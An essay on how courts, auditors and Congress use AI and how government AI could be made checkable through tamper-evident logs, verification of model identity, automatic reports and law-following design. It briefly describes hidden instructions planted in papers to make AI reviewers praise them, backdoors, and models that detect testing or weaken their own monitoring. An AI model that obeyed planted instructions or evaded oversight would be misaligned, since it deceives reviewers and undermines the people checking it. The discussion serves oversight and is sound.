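Searching and summarising are the uses of AI that require the least trust. If a tool reports that page 40 of a file mentions a chatbot, someone can check that page. The risk is that the tool misses relevant documents, because nobody then has a reason to open them.

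AI tools can help courts, auditors and legislators check an agency's reasoning, but some of the tools' findings are harder to verify than others. Suppose a rule would cost $300 million now and bring $1 billion of benefits in 30 years. Economists discount future benefits, and at 3% a year these are worth about $412 million today, so the rule looks worthwhile. At 7% they are worth about $131 million, and it doesn't. If a tool reports that the result depends on the agency's choice of 3%, anyone can confirm that with a calculator. If it reports no problems, staff can't easily tell whether it checked the analysis properly.

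Using AI to recommend a decision requires the most trust, because there is usually no answer to look up. To check a recommendation, a judge has to work through the case herself, so the tool saves her very little effort.

### What auditors use

GAO's public list showed ten AI uses in March 2026, five of them in operation. One searches the audits that recipients of federal grants must file and predicts where problems are likely. The other four group public comments by theme, turn scanned documents into tables, find clauses in new laws that require a GAO audit, and summarise a staff survey. All five help auditors find or sort material, and none is used to judge an agency. A language model for audit staff, the tool that could change daily work most, was still a late-stage prototype. MeriTalk has reported on plans to give more staff access to Galileo, GAO's own model.

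GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) sets stricter rules than most agencies have. A person must review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, the content must rest on sources that someone can verify, and GAO must disclose it. According to the strategy, AI cannot replace site visits and first-hand evidence. GAO rated its data and infrastructure "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and its other four areas "developing".

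Neither document reports how accurate the tools are or how much time they save. GAO has yet to build processes for tracking costs and benefits, and it plans to have measures ready before it updates the strategy in 2027. GAO criticises other agencies for this kind of gap. The gap matters because GAO is losing staff, and Brown told senators that AI should help a smaller workforce deliver results faster. She also thinks other parts of the legislative branch could use some of GAO's tools.

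Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), uses a program called Alice to scan new government tenders every day and email auditors about signs of irregularities. Because the TCU can suspend a tender, it can use these alerts to stop a bad purchase before the government signs the contract. Another program, Sofia, reads an auditor's draft and points out errors and related records. In 2023 the TCU added ChatTCU, a chatbot built on OpenAI's models that answers staff questions. Auditors can easily check an alert from Alice by reading the tender, but they may never look at a tender that Alice doesn't flag.

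### What Congress uses

The House banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and adopted it in September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026 and offered every employee a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*.

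The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that the House had bought 6,000 Copilot licences and that about half were in use by August 2026. One aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of a defence amendment, including the words "Claude responded". Most uses that staff described involved speeches, press contacts, letters from constituents and amendments, but one subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and draft questions for them, which is closer to oversight. A press secretary estimated that Claude saved her three or four hours a week, but that is her own impression and does not measure accuracy.

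House guidance forbids staff from entering constituents' information into a chatbot or letting one finalise legislation. Most of the staff the Post interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House or Senate disciplining anyone for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has written its own policy and does unannounced spot checks.

McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that Senate offices may not use the advanced tools at the centre of the debate over AI regulation. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, explains that Senate policy prohibits any platform that can search internal drives or email by itself. This is a reasonable precaution, given what those drives contain, but it means Senate staff can't leave an agent to work through an archive overnight, while the Defense Logistics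 Agency runs nearly 200 agents.

Staff who examine secret programmes have even less guidance. When the Senate approved chatbots, it was unclear how aides who handle classified material should use them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

### Judges and the withdrawn rulings

In the summer of 2025 two US federal judges issued rulings containing AI-generated errors and withdrew them after litigants complained. Julien Neals in New Jersey said a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission to research a securities case, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Henry Wingate in Mississippi said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on a draft that was released by mistake. Both judges said the drafts had not gone through their usual review.

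Wingate's order had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. It named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and cited statements from four people who may not exist. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version, which still cited a case that doesn't exist. He also removed the original from the public docket and refused to restore it, calling the mistakes "clerical". The appeals court could read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

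On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled the injunction Wingate had later granted and sent the case to another judge (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The court also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so AI was only part of the reason. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The teachers' union and the other plaintiffs, who had done nothing wrong, lost the order that protected them and now have to argue the case again.

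Judges also receive invented citations from the government. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a federal judge sharply criticized a filing by the acting attorney general that cited a nonexistent case. The judge thought AI had probably produced the citation.

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both faulty rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Charles Grassley that the guidance warns judges against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that they verify everything it produces. Under the guidance, judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI but need not disclose it. The judiciary has no national count of how often judges act against lawyers over suspect AI-assisted filings. Neals banned AI from his chambers, while other judges and law professors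 quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) said courts would gain more by embracing it.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and updated since, is more specific about tasks. It accepts AI for summarising long texts and for administration, but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. Judges don't generally have to disclose that they used it. One tax judge, Christopher McNall, chose to do so in a 2025 ruling, explaining that he had used AI to summarise the parties' papers, had checked the summaries and had made the decision himself.

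If a judge privately asks a chatbot how a pollution model works, the parties have no chance to object to the answer, as with a technical adviser's private advice. Disclosing the exchange would give them that chance. If the chatbot also supplies facts that the agency never considered, the judge may have gone outside the administrative record without noticing.

### How accurate the tools are, and why people miss their errors

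People overestimate how well they search documents. In a 1985 study of a lawsuit over a train accident, lawyers searched about 40,000 documents by keyword and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that people working with machine-learning software retrieved 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people who read everything themselves retrieved 59%.

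Summaries have a weaker record, though the tests are old. In 2024 Australia's companies regulator published a trial in which the model Llama 2 summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors gave its summaries 47% of the possible marks and those by the regulator's staff 81%. The AI summaries tended to miss context and dwell on minor points. Another 2024 study, by researchers at Stanford and Yale, found that commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of test questions. Today's models would do much better on both tests, so these figures are a poor guide to current error rates. Each office would have to measure its own tool's error rate on the kinds of documents it handles.

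Evidence on using AI to recommend decisions is mixed. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists experiments on both sides. In one, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a mock war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent, while the judges were swayed more by how sympathetic the defendant was. Jonathan Choi found that small changes in a question's wording could change models' legal judgments. The two sides of a lawsuit might therefore get different answers from the same model if each wrote its own prompt.

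Most guidance relies on a person to catch the errors that remain. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, makes people worse at this than the guidance assumes. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

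Better tools can make people less likely to check for mistakes. If one summary in 200 contains a serious mistake, a clerk who carefully checks 100 of them has about a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, and she may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. Mistakes can also get through after a warning. Wingate's chambers had already received complaints about the first order when it issued a second one that included a fictitious case.

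A summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true. An agency might report on page 4 of a 300-page document that its fraud model is 96% accurate, and disclose in a footnote on page 212 that nobody tested it on people with disabilities. A fair one-page summary would include the accuracy figure but might well omit the footnote, because the report gives it so little space. Someone reading only the summary wouldn't know anything had been left out. Asking the AI tool what the agency did not test would probably bring up the footnote, but the reader would have to think to ask.

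### Whether overseers need AI as good as the executive's

Some people in Congress see adopting AI as a duty. One person familiar with House operations told the Post that Congress can't oversee the executive properly if its own way of working falls behind. LawAI similarly argues that if AI naturally favours the executive, maintaining the constitutional balance may require "differential acceleration", a deliberate effort to develop the other branches' AI faster, especially in the courts. It also asks whether judges should still defer to agencies if AI gives them comparable expertise.

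Caputo thinks attention is what Congress lacks most, and he describes how AI could help. Agencies would put every major rule and its supporting record into a database that congressional staff could question in ordinary language. Staff could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, or how the result changes under a different discount rate. The system could also learn which subjects a member cares about and alert her when, for instance, an agency starts reading a statutory term more broadly. Congress could then respond without waiting years for a lawsuit to reveal the change, and it would rely less on outsiders for warnings.

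AI would be useful to courts, auditors and legislators, and much of this use needs no new technology. But they shouldn't aim to match the executive's AI. An auditor can estimate the error rate of ten million decisions from a sample of 1,000, which takes far less computing power than the agency uses. Overseers do need access to the decisions, and better AI doesn't give them a right to it. When the VA ignored GAO's questions about access to its systems, no AI model could have supplied the answers. Caputo's design also relies on agencies to supply the records, so its answers would miss any memo that an agency left out of the database.

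Caputo concedes that AI cannot compel legislators to oversee agencies if they think oversight would hurt them politically or would rather blame the agencies for unpopular results. So far, congressional offices have mostly used chatbots for the work they were already doing, much of which is publicity and constituent service. One Republican aide had Claude build a database of every reporter he had ever dealt with. An office that wanted to could use the same method to track every promise an agency has made to a committee.

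It also matters who controls the tool. The House's version of Copilot refuses to write text that criticises politicians or parties, which could hinder a committee drafting a report on a cabinet secretary. Axios reported that in 2025 the House was also evaluating USAi, a platform run by the General Services Administration. The GSA is an executive agency, so committee staff using USAi could be typing their questions into a system run by the branch they were investigating. Caputo suggests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could provide independent analysis of agencies' systems, but the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which is also part of the executive branch.

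An AI tool can be useful to overseers even if it came from the executive. Brazil's executive created Alice for its own internal auditors, and the TCU still finds it useful because its auditors can check the results by reading the tenders themselves. The risk is greater when a tool's conclusions are hard to check. If an agency used a chatbot to reject a claim and a law clerk asks the same chatbot whether the rejection was reasonable, it may well repeat the mistake. Kolt warns that AI could make legal doctrine more centralised and brittle. Using a different supplier's model would reduce the risk of repeated mistakes, and so would the contract terms Caputo recommends, which let a public body audit a system and switch to another.

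The executive can also use AI to make oversight harder. An agency that once answered a committee's letter in 20 pages can now produce 2,000 at almost no cost. If a committee's tool wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant documents, it would create about 37 false leads among 3,700 such documents and 10,000 among a million. At five minutes each, one person would need about 21 working weeks to dismiss those 10,000. Documents can also contain instructions to the model that reads them. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A committee can partly protect itself by demanding an index and the original files, and by removing invisible text before any model reads the files.

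### A committee with 3,700 documents

Suppose a congressional committee receives 3,700 documents about an agency that used a chatbot to choose which grants to cancel. That is about as many as the government produced in the humanities grants case. At five minutes each, one person would need about 308 hours to read them, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work.

An AI tool could remove duplicates and put the emails in order within about an hour. It could list every mention of the chatbot and match each prompt to its answer, the spreadsheet that copied the answer and the letter that followed. It could also compare what officials told the committee with what they wrote at the time. In the humanities case, that would have put Cavanaugh's testimony that agency heads made the final decisions beside McDonald's email telling DOGE "it's your decision".

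A tool told to find documents about AI might skip that email because its key words don't mention a chatbot. Staff would have to ask separately who made the decision, and they might not think to if they assumed the agency's head did.

Suppose 120 of the documents matter. The tool flags 150, including 108 of those that matter, and misses the other 12. Staff should read all 150, which takes 12.5 hours. They should also read a random sample of 300 from the 3,550 that the tool rejected, which takes another 25 hours. On average this sample will contain one of the 12 missed documents, but about a third of the time it will contain none. In that case, staff can be 95% confident that the tool missed no more than about 34. They can't conclude that it missed nothing, and the most damaging email might be among those it missed. Still, they have done in a week most of what would have taken two months.

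Some checks have to be done by hand however good the tool is. Before a member reads an email aloud at a hearing, someone has to open the original and confirm who wrote it, when, and whether the author was stating his own view or quoting somebody else's. Apparent contradictions also need checking, because an official who said the agency made "the final decision" may have meant only that its head signed the letters. The documents may not settle this, so the committee has to ask him.

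AI tools can't find a document that the agency never handed over. An official may have used a chatbot on his own phone, or settled the list of grants in a meeting where nobody took minutes. Even a perfect summary of the 27 documents the government first filed in the humanities case would have left out DOGE's use of ChatGPT.

AI can help committee staff notice some of the gaps in the files. It could flag that an email refers to a missing attachment, that weekly reports exist for only five weeks out of eight, or that there is nothing from the mailbox of someone copied on 200 messages. The committee can then demand those specific items, and such a demand is harder to refuse than a request for everything. But the committee still needs a chair willing to issue the subpoena, and if officials set their messages to delete themselves, as McDonald did, there may be nothing left to hand over.

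## Building government AI so that it can be checked

A committee can't obtain a prompt that nobody kept, so legislators could require AI systems to produce evidence as they work instead of relying on officials to keep it. A system could log every prompt, output and model version in a form that reveals any later change. It could also send reports to a committee or auditor without an official's permission, or carry out a court's order as soon as it is issued. Another proposal, known as law-following AI, is to build systems that refuse unlawful instructions. Agencies could start logging now, but the other three proposals are still mostly theoretical.

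### Logs that show tampering

For each decision, the system would record the prompt, the output, the model version, the responsible official and the time. It would then compute a hash of the entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character, and copy it into the next entry. To hide a change to entry 500, someone would have to recompute every entry after it. An agency that controls the whole log could do that, so it should deposit the latest hash each day with an outside body such as GAO. GAO could not read the records from the hash, but could later use it to tell whether the agency had rewritten them.

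Logging an AI agent's actions takes little time or storage. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking and recording each action adds less than ten milliseconds. If each decision produced 20 kilobytes of text, a million decisions would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording more, including the plans an agent rejected. It makes the organisation that uses the agent responsible for protecting the logs, but in government this would leave the logs in the hands of the agency under scrutiny.

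US rules require much less. No prominent bill in Congress appears to require agencies to log their use of AI, so the National Archives applies the Federal Records Act of 1950. It did so in a memo dated 21 August, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" a chat that stays on ChatGPT or Claude. Even a complete log of what staff type into an AI system isn't a federal record just because the agency keeps it, though it becomes one if, for example, the agency uses it to investigate an employee. Some products let users switch the log off, and each agency decides what counts as a record. Ramzanali and Mullins warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (2026) that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use shield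 their decisions from oversight.

Stricter record-keeping rules are possible. In August 2025, the US Army told the owners of its systems to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records, ExecutiveGov reported. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, though *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that EU governments have approved a delay to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Organisations that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been too short for Robodebt, which ran for more than four years.

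A log can be unaltered and still incomplete. Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, "No field reveals an event that was never written." Zhao proposes comparing the log with a record that the AI system doesn't write. In a hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The auditor compares the agent's log with records from the mail server that every outgoing email must pass through and from a separate server that issues approvals. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the approval server. If that server's records are complete, the email disproves the firm's claim.

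A benefits agency could use the same method. If its mail system sent 50,000 refusals and the AI log contains only 48,000, then someone made 2,000 decisions another way. Those decisions may be proper, but an auditor would know to ask about them.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An agency's log may record the right model name even though a modified version produced the answers. When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the agency sees only the name and the answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a customer can't tell from the name whether the supplier has modified the model. The supplier might have compressed it to save money, for instance, and an auditor's tests of the original might not apply to the compressed copy.

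Outsiders can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour that it is a substitute. *CertClaim* (2026) describes a test for services that run AI coding agents. When comparing an honest service with one running a substitute, the test ranked the second as more suspicious at least 98% of the time for nearly every substitute tried. The exceptions were some blends of a model with its predecessor. This gap is worrying because agencies are most likely to encounter small updates to familiar models. The test would also need adapting for benefit claims.

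*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes running the model in a sealed part of a processor that the computer's operator can't read or change. The chip would sign a fingerprint of the model, the scoring criteria and the instructions, and the system would link that signed fingerprint to fingerprints of the application and the result. An auditor could then check that the agency used the approved model, criteria and instructions without showing applicants how it scores them. Everyone would depend on the chip's manufacturer, and Bicakci stresses that the design cannot show whether a decision was good.

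Verifying a copy of a model would not reveal a fault that was in the original, such as a "backdoor", a hidden flaw that makes a system behave unlawfully under certain conditions. LawAI asks how Congress could be confident that a system has no backdoor. AI developers have also reported models that detect when they are being tested and agents that weakened their own monitoring, so a system's reports about itself are not enough.

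### Reports to a committee or auditor

LawAI also asks whether executive AI could send committees updates in real time, answer subpoenas automatically or report wrongdoing to Congress on its own. No government agency appears to have such a system. Brazil's Alice comes fairly close, but it reads public tenders rather than an agency's internal files.

The easiest form of automatic reporting would cover events and numbers. An agency's system could notify GAO whenever someone changed the model, switched off the log or altered the instructions, or when the refusal rate moved by more than three percentage points. GAO would keep its own copy of each report, so the agency couldn't withdraw one later. This would also help with a weakness in Caputo's dossier, because the agency would no longer be the only one that knew it had changed its model. O'Keefe suggests that other AI systems could produce the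 reports Congress would require under his approval plan.

Automatic whistleblowing is much harder, because the system has to judge what counts as wrongdoing. Suppose it reviews a million decisions a year, of which 20 are abuses, and wrongly reports one in every 1,000 proper decisions. Even if it catches all 20 abuses, the committee will receive about 1,020 reports, only 2% of them genuine, and staff will probably stop reading them.

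A president might object that automatic reports invade executive privilege, because a live feed would disclose prompts before anyone could claim they were confidential. The closest test of this argument is the current dispute over the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply. Judge John Bates ruled on 20 May that the White House must keep obeying it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported that appeals judges at an October hearing looked for a limit to the power the government claimed.

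The dispute already extends to chatbots. Press reports said that in December 2025 President Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured him a few weeks later. In a letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia told Trump that any prompts he and his staff had used for official business, and the answers, belong to the United States. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that there is no evidence that Grok's answer determined the operation. But nobody outside the White House can judge how much the answer mattered without seeing the exchange.

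The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) sets out the main replies to the Justice Department. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave the government custody of Richard Nixon's papers and tapes. The Court gave weight to the records staying with executive branch officials, and it noted that Congress had long regulated agencies' documents. Congress can therefore very probably require agencies to keep AI logs, but a requirement to send a committee a live feed of prompts would be on weaker legal ground.

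As a compromise, the system could send the committee an index of the log, and the agency would then have perhaps 14 days to claim privilege over particular entries. The committee would at least know which entries the agency had withheld. Reports of refusal rates and model changes are much less of a problem, because they don't disclose anyone's advice.

### Carrying out court orders

LawAI asks whether designers could make executive AI comply with court orders automatically. The most detailed plan for connecting AI systems to the law in this way is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. They would enter each AI agent in an independent registry and tie it to a legally responsible person or organisation. Before each act, software would check the agent's permissions, taking account of the statutes and court decisions then in force. Withdrawing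 the permissions would end the agent's authority to act. The architecture is still a design, and its creators list practical testing among the open questions. To help a judge in a case against the government, the registry must also be independent of the agency being sued.

Orders to stop doing something suit this approach well. If a judge bars an agency from collecting debts from 400 named people, software can check every demand against the list. Such a check might have prevented some of the immigration agency's violations of court orders in Minnesota, if they were oversights. An agency could still defy the judge by switching the check off, but someone would have to do it deliberately, and a copy of the log kept outside the agency would record when.

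Other orders need interpretation. If a court tells an agency to reconsider a claim under the correct legal test, someone has to turn the ruling into instructions for the software, and that would normally be the agency that lost. Obeying immediately is also risky, because an order might be forged or a higher court may suspend it within hours, and an agency can resume collecting a debt more easily than it can recover money it has paid out. The system should therefore pause automatically once it has confirmed that an order is genuine, and leave the rest to officials who report back to the judge.

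Automatic compliance also can't extend a ruling beyond the people it covers. If a system had immediately complied with Terry Carney's Robodebt rulings, it would have corrected only the few debts he ruled on.

### Refusing unlawful instructions

Law-following AI is meant to prevent illegal actions before a court has to intervene. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and others to design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit the people they work for. The proposal borrows from the law of agency, which assumes that someone acting for another must still obey the law. Commercial models already refuse some requests, but under their makers' rules, such as a ban on serious help with weapons that could cause mass casualties.

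The system would also have to record each refusal somewhere the official can't delete it. Otherwise he could keep rewording the instruction until the model complied, and nobody else would know it had refused.

The hardest problem is deciding whose reading of the law the system should follow. Suppose a White House system was ordered in April 2026 to delete the president's chatbot records. The Justice Department's opinion, which by custom binds the executive, was that the records law had no force, but Judge Bates ruled a month later that it did. The system would have deleted the records if it followed the government's lawyers. It might have kept them if it followed its supplier's lawyers, but then a private company would be overruling the president on a constitutional question.

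O'Keefe raises the same problem about contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a model, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March 2026 a judge granted the company a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. The ruling doesn't settle who decides what "lawful" means in other contracts. If the department decides, the limit may be little more than its own opinion of what the law allows.

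A partial answer is to have the system refuse only plainly illegal instructions, much as soldiers must disobey plainly illegal orders. It would refuse to invent evidence against a claimant or ignore a final court judgment. When competent lawyers disagree about whether an instruction is legal, it would follow the instruction but log it and alert an inspector general. This safeguard would not have stopped the order to reject every late document, because a lawyer could have argued either side.

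A law-following system could also do great harm legally. If an agency told it to cut spending, it might find every technical defect that a statute accepts as grounds for refusal, including thousands that officials would have overlooked. Following the law would not prevent this, since loopholes, in O'Keefe's words, "remain legal by definition".

### A chatbot and a spreadsheet

Agencies may not want to buy a system that reports on the people who use it, and officials may avoid the system if their agency does buy it. Congress can manage the first problem by making logging a condition of paying for AI. Staff are also used to some monitoring, and the National Archives memo describes an agency that logs everything employees do on its AI platform. The difference is that people outside the agency might see this log, and an official who dislikes that can use another chatbot.

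Suppose an official pastes 1,000 grant descriptions into an ordinary chatbot outside any approved system, much as DOGE did in the humanities case. He asks whether each grant conflicts with the president's policy, copies the answers into a spreadsheet and sends it to the agency head, who cancels every grant marked "yes".

The approved system's log would contain nothing about this. The spreadsheet would probably be a federal record, because the agency saved it and acted on it, but the question he asked might exist only in his chatbot account. The supplier may hold a copy, and records requests can sometimes reach such chats, though an investigator would need a reason to ask for them. Journalists in Washington state used such requests to obtain city officials' ChatGPT conversations, according to the California Special Districts Association's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026).

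Zhao's method suggests that the software that pays the grants is a better place to look, because the official can avoid the approved AI system but the cancellations still have to go through the payment software. That software could be set up to block a cancellation until someone entered who had reviewed the grant and with what tools. The official could lie, but the entries might reveal it. For example, if two people claimed to have reviewed 1,000 grants in two eight-hour days, they would have spent less than two minutes on each.

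If an agency cancelled 1,000 grants, a committee would already have heard from the grantees by the time it received an automatic report from the payment software. The report would be more useful if the agency were quietly refusing a few applications a week. Automatic compliance with court orders would not uncover either practice, but it could restore the cancelled grants quickly once a judge ordered it.

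A law-following chatbot would probably have answered the question, because asking whether a grant conflicts with a policy is legal and the chatbot has no information about what the official will do with the spreadsheet. If it had refused, he could have searched for keywords instead. The person most likely to expose him is a colleague who receives the spreadsheet and asks who wrote the explanations.
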